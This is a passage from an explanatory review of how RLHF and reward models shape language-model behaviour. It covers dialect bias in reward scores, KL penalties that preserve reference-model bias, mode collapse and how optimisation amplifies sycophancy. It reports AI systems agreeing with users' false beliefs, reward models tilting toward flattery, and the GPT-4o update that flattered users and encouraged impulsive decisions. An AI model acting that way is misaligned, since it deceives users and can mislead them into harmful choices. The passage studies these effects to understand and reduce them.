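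On average, the 17 reward models picked the better response 4 percentage points less often in AAL, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher than a response that revealed the PIN. After translation into AAL, it scored the response that revealed the PIN higher. All 17 also gave lower scores to AAL responses than to their mainstream originals, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 scored the mainstream version of the response higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

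Part of this may be a reaction to odd spelling. In one translated response, the rules turned "upload" into "uploat", which looks like a typing error, and a reward model that penalises such errors would score the response lower even if dialect had no effect. Results on human-written text give this explanation some support. People rewrote 2,365 AAL texts, most of them tweets, in mainstream English. Six reward models preferred the mainstream versions, nine preferred the AAL versions and two showed no clear preference. However, those texts came without prompts and looked little like chatbot responses, so they cannot settle the question either.

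*The Dialect Tax* finds a much less consistent pattern. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer after mainstream English and AAL versions of each of 1,200 reasoning questions. Eight showed a significant average difference, but five of these gave higher scores after the mainstream version and three after the AAL version. The direction also varied by task. On average, scores were higher after mainstream English for algorithm questions and after AAL for logic and planning questions. These task-level effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations.

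The base model also affected the scores. The Skywork reward model based on Qwen 8B scored answers 0.48 points higher after mainstream questions, while the one based on Llama 8B scored them 0.22 points lower. Of two Ai2 reward models, the one with a pretrained base scored answers 0.41 points higher after mainstream questions, and the one with an instruction-tuned base scored them 0.19 points lower.

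These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies measured different things. Preference labels compare responses to the same prompt, so they do little to determine whether a reward model gives higher scores after one wording of a question than after another. It is therefore not surprising that the sign of this difference varies. If a prompt's dialect shifts the scores of all responses equally, the policy also has no incentive to write in either dialect. *The Dialect Tax* is good evidence that a question's dialect affects scores, but not that training would push the policy's own writing in one direction.

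Mire and colleagues compared two versions of a response to the same prompt, as training does. Their result suggests that optimisation would favour mainstream English, at least over AAL produced by rules.

In a separate test, *The Dialect Tax* scored single tokens as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than tokens found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate". This result is hard to interpret because the words differ in meaning as well as dialect.

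Whether a preference for mainstream responses counts as a bias also depends on what AAL speakers want from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite work in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Such preferences don't justify the drop in accuracy, because nobody benefits from a reward model that confuses good and bad answers. Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs partly because the preference datasets contain so little AAL.

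### Whose survey answers score highest

Judges also bring opinions to their labels, and these may not represent the people who later use the model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers that 60 demographic groups in the United States gave to 493 survey questions. Each reward model scored every answer option, and a softmax turned the scores into percentages by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. Elle then measured how far these percentages were from each group's answers.

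The seven reward models that Elle ran in 2024 most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views. How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of the groups was fairly similar across all seven, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

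Some of that common ranking could reflect how divided each group is, rather than opinions the reward models share. A softmax turns scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for three options into 37%, 33% and 30%, but turns scores of 2, 0 and −2 into 87%, 12% and 2%. A reward model whose scores barely differ will therefore seem close to any evenly divided group and far from any group that mostly agrees. The comparison also does not show whether the opinions came from the preference labels or from the base model.

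Elle found that reward models agreed less on stereotypes. In a test where the right answer was often that the text didn't give enough information, one reward model never chose that answer and another chose it most of the time. Prompting reward models to represent a particular group made little difference, and in most cases they matched the group's answers better without the prompt.

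## How the penalty for leaving the reference model preserves its bias

Training with a reward model that matched people's preferences exactly could still produce a biased policy, because the optimal policy also depends on the reference model's probabilities.

### The odds between two answers

Writing out π* for answers y₁ and y₂ and dividing one by the other cancels the rescaling constant:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β )

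Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. The final odds are the reference model's odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

Suppose a prompt asks for a drink suggestion, the only answers are coffee and tea, and 60% of people prefer the coffee answer. An accurate Bradley-Terry reward model scores coffee log(60/40), or 0.405 points, above tea. The reward factor is then 1.5 with β = 1, about 58 with β = 0.1 (1.5 to the tenth power), and 1.04 with β = 10. The table shows coffee's share at the optimum for three reference models.

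| Coffee's share in the reference model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 21% | 27% | 94% |

A strong penalty leaves the reference model's split between coffee and tea almost unchanged, and a weak one nearly eliminates tea, even though 40% of people prefer it. An evenly split reference model with β = 1 gives the correct 60% share for coffee, but tuning β can't correct every reference model. If the reference model chooses coffee 20% of the time, a β of about 0.23 raises that share to 60%, but the same β raises a share of 80% to 96%. No β can lower 80% to 60%, because the reward favours coffee and can only raise its share.

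*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Values this small amplify even trivial preferences. If 51% of people prefer one of two synonyms and the reference model uses both equally, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 uses the favourite 98% of the time. A real policy may differ, because training may stop well short of the optimum and a reward model may understate or overstate how strongly people feel.

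### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. Either a small penalty weight β or a lopsided reference model can cause it. If the reference model gives coffee a probability of 99.9%, then at β = 1 coffee keeps more than 99.8% after fine-tuning, even if 60% of people prefer tea.

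To test whether reference models are this lopsided, the researchers sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt and compared their probabilities, using Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

This is weaker evidence of lopsided opinions than it seems. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length, as Xiao and colleagues point out. A three-word suggestion of tea may be far more probable than any particular paragraph about coffee, even if the model recommends coffee more often. To find which drink the model favors, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses recommending each.

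Replacing the KL penalty with a different one does not remove the bias. KL is one of the f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Xiao and colleagues argue that for any f-divergence penalty, the optimum still multiplies each answer's reference probability by some function of its reward.

One popular alternative is forward KL, which averages the log-ratio over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. Many researchers expect it to preserve variety better. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derived its optimum:

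π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

The constant Λ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.1, this formula gives coffee 96% when its reference share is 80%, and 81% when its reference share is 20%. Tea gets a larger share than under the usual penalty, but coffee's share still depends on the reference model and is far from 60%.

### A penalty that recovers the 60/40 split

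Xiao and colleagues then worked backwards, looking for a term R(π) that would make the optimal policy match the reward model's preferences. With π_i for the share of answer i, the problem is to maximise the sum of π_i · ( r_i + R(π_i) ) while the shares add up to one. At the maximum, r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) has the same value for every answer. Matching the preferences also requires each π_i to be proportional to exp(r_i), so r_i must equal log π_i plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

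d/dπ [ π · R(π) ] = −log π + constant

The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The new objective is therefore

maximise E[ r(x, y) − log π(y|x) ]

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The reference model no longer appears, and the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r), which gives coffee exactly 60%. This result requires an entropy weight of exactly 1. With a weight of 0.1, the reward factor would again be 58 and coffee would get 98%.

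In practice, removing the reference model degraded the text, because the KL penalty had been keeping it fluent as well as preserving the reference model's bias. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, token by token, and is usually low for natural writing. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344 with the new objective, against about 7 with the KL penalty. The difference was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48, but one of its sample outputs repeated the word "thank" over and over. Almost every possible sequence of tokens is gibberish, and a reward model trained on real responses may not score gibberish low enough to rule it out.

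The proposed solution applies the entropy term only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. The reference model still determines which responses are plausible, but no longer affects their relative probabilities under the policy.

They tested this conditional version by measuring the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, where zero would be a perfect match. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, and the method beat the KL penalty in every setting they tried. But the average length of the Llama responses also grew from 108 to 254, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to encourage variety. The divergence depends on the probabilities of whole responses, so differences in length could account for part of the result.

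Slocum and colleagues reduce the reference model's influence without removing it. The KL penalty combines two parts: a reward for entropy, and a cost for responses that the reference model finds improbable. Their method gives the entropy its own weight, α, and leaves β on the cost. The optimum becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp( r(x, y) / α )

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, coffee gets 63% when its reference share is 80% and 57% when it is 20%, both close to the target. But in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, text quality began to drop at high values of α. The best results came from values between β and 1, so in practice the method matches preferences somewhat less accurately to keep the text good.

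### Mode collapse when the answers are equally good

Checkable rewards give every correct answer the same score, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers for any positive penalty weight β. If 80% of the reference model's correct solutions use one method and 20% use another, the optimal policy's correct solutions will split the same way. Lowering β makes wrong solutions rarer but doesn't change the split.

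GX-Chen and colleagues use this result and the large effect of small reward gaps to explain mode collapse, in which a policy settles on one of several good answers. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times likelier than another that was equally likely under the reference model. They conclude that the optimal policy under the usual objective is often collapsed, so better optimisation would not prevent collapse.

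In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most runs that number was 1, which the base model already produced more often.

The objective alone cannot explain this result, so something in the training process must have contributed. With equal rewards, the optimum never favours the number that is less likely under the base model, yet some runs evidently settled on 2. Runs that settled on 1 also favoured it more strongly than the optimum does, unless the base model was already almost certain to choose it.

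Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study a simple policy with one adjustable score per outcome, trained by exact gradient ascent on the average reward. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i its advantage, then

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one has a larger p, so its lead grows. Suppose a policy starts with 40% on one correct answer, 10% on another and 50% on a wrong one. Under the equation, the first answer's share of the correct responses rises from 80% to about 97% by the time accuracy reaches 99%. This shift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

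A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards the reference model's, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation. But the pull is proportional to the penalty's coefficient, β, so a small penalty may correct the drift very slowly.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. In GRPO, it estimates that probability by counting outcomes within the group. If six of eight rollouts answer 1 and two answer 2, and both answers are correct, ordinary GRPO gets no learning signal from the group. The scaled rewards are 1.33 for each 1 and 4 for each 2, so the update favours the rarer answer. The process is in balance when each outcome's share is proportional to its reward, so equally good answers end up with equal shares.

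On a benchmark where each problem has many valid solutions, samples from a policy trained with ordinary GRPO covered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the 3D structures and 10% of the Boolean programs. With scaling, coverage was 44%, 90% and 61%. The method relies on counting outcomes, which is easy for numbers and graphs but hard for essays, where every response in a group is different. Small groups also give poor estimates. With four rollouts per group, coverage on the causal task was only 18%.

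Scaling would not automatically fix the coffee example either, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero and adding a constant to both scores changes the result. Scores of 1.405 and 1 would give coffee 58%, while 10.405 and 10 would give it 51%. Using exp(r) as the reward would restore 60%.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy gives a bonus to good responses that are unlikely under the reference model, just large enough to offset their low probability. With this bonus, many runs in the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. But if coffee and tea both count as good, the method gives each 50%, which removes both the reference model's bias and people's actual preference. Where developers know the right proportions in advance, they can instead reward the policy for matching them. *MaD-RL* (2026) does this by counting how often each category appears in the rollouts.

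### Does full support prevent collapse?

A policy can effectively collapse onto a few options despite the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimal policy, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. For example, if 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the other answer a probability of about 0.0001%, so about one in a million users would see it.

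A better version of the objection applies to checkable rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers kept in their original proportions.

This holds only if the policy can represent that distribution exactly. A real network can only approximate it, and Dymetman uses an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct, to show how a small β affects which approximation is chosen. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the original mix of correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Below a β of about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because the extra five points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for losing variety. With no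 penalty, full support is no longer guaranteed either.

### When a policy should match the spread of preferences

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. The reference model's influence is useful when it carries knowledge of grammar and facts, as the gibberish from OPT-1.3B shows, but it is harder to defend when it carries whichever leaning on a contested question happened to be common in the pretraining text.

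If 60% of judges choose the correct answer to a factual question, a good model should give that answer nearly every time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want a model to match the split in judges' preferences only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

Some disagreement between raters is just error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that much of this is probably random noise. When disagreement is noise, favouring the majority filters out mistakes. A 60/40 split in the labels could mean that 40% of people firmly prefer tea, or that everyone slightly prefers coffee and sometimes picks tea. Matching the split protects a real minority in the first case but reproduces noise in the second. The reward model assigns the same scores in both cases.

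## When optimising a reward amplifies a behaviour

The coffee and tea example had two answers, each with a fixed score. A behaviour such as flattery covers many responses with different scores, so predicting whether fine-tuning will make it more common requires comparing the distribution of scores for flattering responses with the distribution for all other responses.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make this comparison for behaviours in general and apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied. For example, a user might ask whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and add that the answer is probably yes. A sycophantic response agrees, while a corrective one explains that muscle can shrink but cannot become fat.

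### The covariance condition

Let g(x, y) equal 1 if response y agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of g over a policy's responses is then the policy's agreement rate. From the formula for π*, the optimal policy's agreement rate is the reference model's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over all the reference model's responses. Subtracting the reference model's own agreement rate gives

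E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

(Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so their formula has exp(βr).) Since Z(x) is always positive, the optimal policy agrees more often than the reference model exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing responses have larger reward factors on average than correcting ones. The same formula works if g flags bold text or a political slant.

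When g is either 1 or 0, the formula simplifies. Let p be the reference model's agreement rate, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) among its agreeing responses, and m₀ the average among its correcting ones:

change in agreement rate = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x), where Z(x) = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀

Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores 0.5 points above every correcting one. With β = 1, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5), or 1.65, and agreement rises to 41%. With β = 0.25, it is exp(2), or 7.4, and agreement rises to 76%.

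The factor p · (1 − p) is largest when the reference model agrees half the time and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A model that agrees 99% of the time can increase its agreement by only one percentage point. For a model that agrees 1% of the time, the same reward advantage raises the rate to 1.6% with β = 1 and 7% with β = 0.25. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident enough to ignore the user's opinion will show almost no amplification, but this holds only while the reward ratio is moderate. With β = 0.05 the ratio is about 22,000, and agreement would rise from 1% to more than 99%.

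Actual training may never get that far, because a policy learns only from responses it produces. At a 1% agreement rate, 96% of groups of four rollouts contain no agreeing response. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Qwen3-8B was directly rewarded for sycophancy using GRPO with groups of four. The model strongly favoured disagreement at the start, and after 750 steps it had only begun to shift.

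### When stronger optimisation reverses the effect

Optimisation is weak when β is large. In that case exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, and the change in the agreement rate is approximately

Cov_ref(g, r) / β = p · (1 − p) · (reward tilt) / β

For a given prompt, the reward tilt is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. Weak optimisation therefore raises agreement if the tilt is positive and lowers it if negative. In the example with a constant advantage of 0.5, the approximation gives an agreement rate of 40.5% at β = 1, close to the exact 41.4%.

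Under strong optimisation, average scores can mislead because the exponential weights the highest scores so heavily. Suppose corrections always score 0.5, while agreeing responses score 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreeing responses then average 0.3, so the tilt is −0.2. The table compares this case with the constant advantage; both start from 30% agreement.

| β | Agreement always scores 0.5 higher | Agreement scores 3 one time in ten, otherwise 0 |
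|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 41% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 99.9% |

Weak optimisation lowers agreement slightly, but strong optimisation makes it almost universal. A lemma in the paper shows that agreement rises as β falls whenever agreeing responses have the higher average reward under the current policy. At first their average is lower, but optimisation also shifts the policy from agreeing responses that score 0 towards those that score 3. At β ≈ 5.1, the high scorers make up one in six of the agreeing responses, raising their average reward to 0.5. Any further optimisation increases agreement, which passes its original 30% at β ≈ 2.7.

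Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, in which weak optimisation increases agreement but strong optimisation reduces it, because a few corrections score extremely well. A developer who knows only the average scores therefore cannot be sure whether strong optimisation will increase or reduce agreement. Slocum and colleagues call values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 typical. At those values, the highest scores could easily matter more than the averages, depending on the scale of the rewards.

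### Best-of-N depends on rank

Best-of-N has a similar formula. Let U(y) be the probability that another sample from the reference model scores no higher than y. Response y wins if it beats the other N − 1 samples, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1) if there are no ties. Any of the N samples could be the winner, so the change in the agreement rate is

N · Cov_ref( g, U^(N−1) )

Best-of-4 sampling depends only on the order of the scores. If every agreeing response outscored every correction, it would raise agreement from 30% to 76% whether the gap was 0.5 points or 0.001.

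The example with rare high scores also reverses under best-of-N, and much more sharply. Of the reference model's responses, 3% agree with the user and score 3, 27% agree and score 0, and 70% correct the user and score 0.5. The selected response agrees if at least one sample scores 3 or if all of them score 0. That happens 12% of the time with four samples, 39% with 16 and 86% with 64. A small N mostly filters out the agreeing responses that score 0, but as N grows, the samples become more likely to include one that scores 3.

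### From preference labels to reward tilt

The tilt has to come from somewhere, and the obvious place to look is the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the judges' choice, log( P / (1 − P) ), where P is the probability that they prefer the first response. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all mixed pairs, meaning pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response to the same prompt:

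B(x) = average of log( P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁) )

Here y₁ is the response that agrees and y₀ is the one that corrects. If the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, B(x) equals the reward tilt. If judges prefer the agreeing response in 62% of every kind of mixed pair, the tilt is 0.5, enough to raise agreement from 30% to 76% at β = 0.25.

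The tilt depends on the average log-odds that agreement wins, so it can go against agreement even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth, perhaps an obviously dangerous answer, wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs, but its average log-odds are −0.09 because the log-odds for a 1% win rate are strongly negative.

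Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, and when they don't, B(x) and the tilt can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B(x) is 0.32 and the tilt is −0.07. They also prove that the tilt must be positive if B(x) is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and that error is two percentage points, this guarantee holds when B(x) exceeds 0.22.

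Judges may prefer a response that agrees with a false claim because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the effect of shared false beliefs is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, and that independent labellers would produce less sycophantic reward models.

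There is good evidence that some judges favour agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of people's choices. But a preference for agreement is only a problem when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded both how far responses in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

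In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so its large margin fits the conjecture about who does the labelling, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

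Bhattacharjee and colleagues take these results as evidence against the simple account that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. Their interpretation seems right about the labels, but a modest preference can still have a large effect on a policy. If the 35.5 to 24.9 split held for mixed pairs, the tilt would be about 0.35, and optimising with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreement by about 35.

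Replacing human judges with AI ones does not necessarily remove the bias towards sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model used a constitution that discourages sycophancy to label preferences, but the reward model fitted to those labels gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### Measuring the tilt in public reward models

To see how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions where the user either adds a mistaken guess or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". They sampled 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with a hidden instruction to support the user's position and 64 with one to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored every response.

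The reward models gave truthful responses a higher average score on most prompts, but they scored agreement with the user higher on roughly 30–40%, which is enough to matter. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The two hidden instructions may also have changed the style of the responses. Supportive answers may sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the measured tilt could be a preference for style. A sample of 64 responses can also easily miss rare high scores. If one agreeing response in 1,000 scored extremely well, a sample of 64 would include no such response 94% of the time.

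The researchers next tested the theory's main prediction. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to responses from a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3 that had received no hidden instruction. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. This match was likely from the start, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses. However, the test also shows that a tilt measured on artificially prompted responses carries over to another model's ordinary responses. A version of the SFT model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, although one pair of models is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

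These three reward models are fairly old and small, but newer ones also sometimes score a user's wrong answer above the correct one. How often this happens depends heavily on the subject. Fein and colleagues found a rate of 12% on one set of general-knowledge questions and 51% on grade-school maths for the Skywork reward model based on Llama 8B.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect in reinforcement learning. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they had a language model write one set of scoring instructions that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. They did not mention sycophancy when requesting the instructions, but those for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against each set.

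After 10 steps, policies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap was 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when it was positive for all 20 values. The theory predicts this growth with continued optimisation when the tilt is positive. The effect is small even though the team chose the values to produce it, and for 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were positive and others negative.

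### How much preference training adds

The condition also allows preference training to leave sycophancy unchanged or reduce it, and both happen. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. The SFT models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy of the preference-trained ones, so most of it was inherited.

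*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger increase in one of the same models, OLMo 3. When challenged on factual questions it had answered correctly, the SFT version switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the version trained with DPO switched 32% of the time. On Yang and colleagues' most similar benchmark, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

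The first increase multiplies the odds by 3.5 and the second by 1.15. The two tests use different questions and different kinds of pressure, so the tilt may differ. The model may also almost always give in on some questions and almost never on others. The average could still be 60%, but p · (1 − p) would be close to zero on every prompt, so little could change.

The account based on mixed pairs does not easily explain the increase in OLMo 3. About half of the model's preference pairs used Qwen3-32B for every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B for every rejected one. Blank and colleagues searched the data and found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, none of which showed the model giving in sycophantically, so there were practically no mixed pairs to learn from. But Qwen3-32B gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the policy also learned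 this difference. When the team trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%.

If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the implicit reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. This reward favours agreement on any prompt where the first model agrees more often than the second, even if the prompt isn't in the data. Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on response pairs from different combinations of models. The log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variance in the policies' sycophancy rates.

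Shapira and colleagues claim that only mixed pairs create a tilt. This holds for an idealised reward function whose values can be set separately for each prompt. A neural network generalises across prompts, so its tilt on false beliefs can come from labels about other subjects. The tilt can also come from the base model, as with the reward models that favour "love" or "freedom".

### The GPT-4o rollback

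The best-known case of amplified sycophancy in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

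OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

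This explanation fits the theory well, because when a developer adds up several rewards, the tilt of the total is the weighted sum of their tilts. Suppose the primary reward has a tilt of −0.3 and user ratings have a tilt of +0.4. If the ratings have half the weight of the primary reward, the total tilt is −0.1, and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. At equal weight, the total is +0.1, and the same optimisation increases sycophancy. The ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the strongest bias.

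OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes reward measurements or tests that remove one change at a time. The thumbs data may therefore have contributed less than the memory changes did, or less than some interaction between the two.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released it anyway. A trial that relies on users' approval is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in it.

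### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

If a positive tilt causes the increase, a developer can try to cancel it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β) and leaves m₀ unchanged. Agreement stays at the reference model's rate when the two become equal, which requires

λ = β · log( m₁ / m₀ )

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. For a constant reward advantage of 0.5, the required penalty λ is 0.5 at any β. In the example with rare high scores, λ is 0 at β = 5, 0.57 at β = 1 and 1.9 at β = 0.25, so a developer who optimises harder by lowering β may need a larger penalty.

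Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest possible correction. It gives the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. The divergence has two parts, one for the overall split between agreeing and corrective responses and one for the mix of responses within each group. Because the penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing response by the same amount, it leaves the mix within each group the same as under ordinary RLHF and changes the split only as far as the limit on agreement requires.

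The penalty prevents amplification but does not remove inherited sycophancy. If the SFT model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, so does the corrected policy. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the proposed method uses a single value for all prompts with a false belief. This controls the average rate of agreement, but agreement may still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

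Above all, the method needs a reliable detector. The detector must identify when the user's belief is false, or the penalty would also discourage agreement with true statements. It must also detect agreement that a response only implies. Even a fairly good detector may not be enough. In the example with a constant advantage of 0.5, a perfect detector with λ = 0.5 would keep agreement at 30%. If the detector misses a fifth of agreeing responses, those responses keep their full advantage, and agreement rises to 49% at β = 0.25 and 93% at β = 0.1.

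Similar penalties can work. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) detected signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity and subtracted a penalty for them from the reward, which made several open models less sycophantic. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) includes an agreement penalty in a GRPO reward, alongside terms for resisting pressure and following the evidence. But Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their minimal penalty. Its main attraction is that it might keep more of RLHF's other benefits than a cruder penalty would, but this has not been tested end to end.

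A detector that examines individual responses also finds little to flag when the training data contain no visible sycophancy. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the DPO training of OLMo 3 on data in which a language model had flagged fewer than 1% of the responses as sycophantic. Adjusting the reward of individual examples worked no better than lowering the learning rate. It reduced sycophancy, but it also reduced how much the model learned from its preference data. Such a detector can work better in reinforcement learning, but only if the developer includes prompts that express false beliefs, so that the policy's agreement with them is visible in its rollouts.

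## When the model's own outputs become its training data

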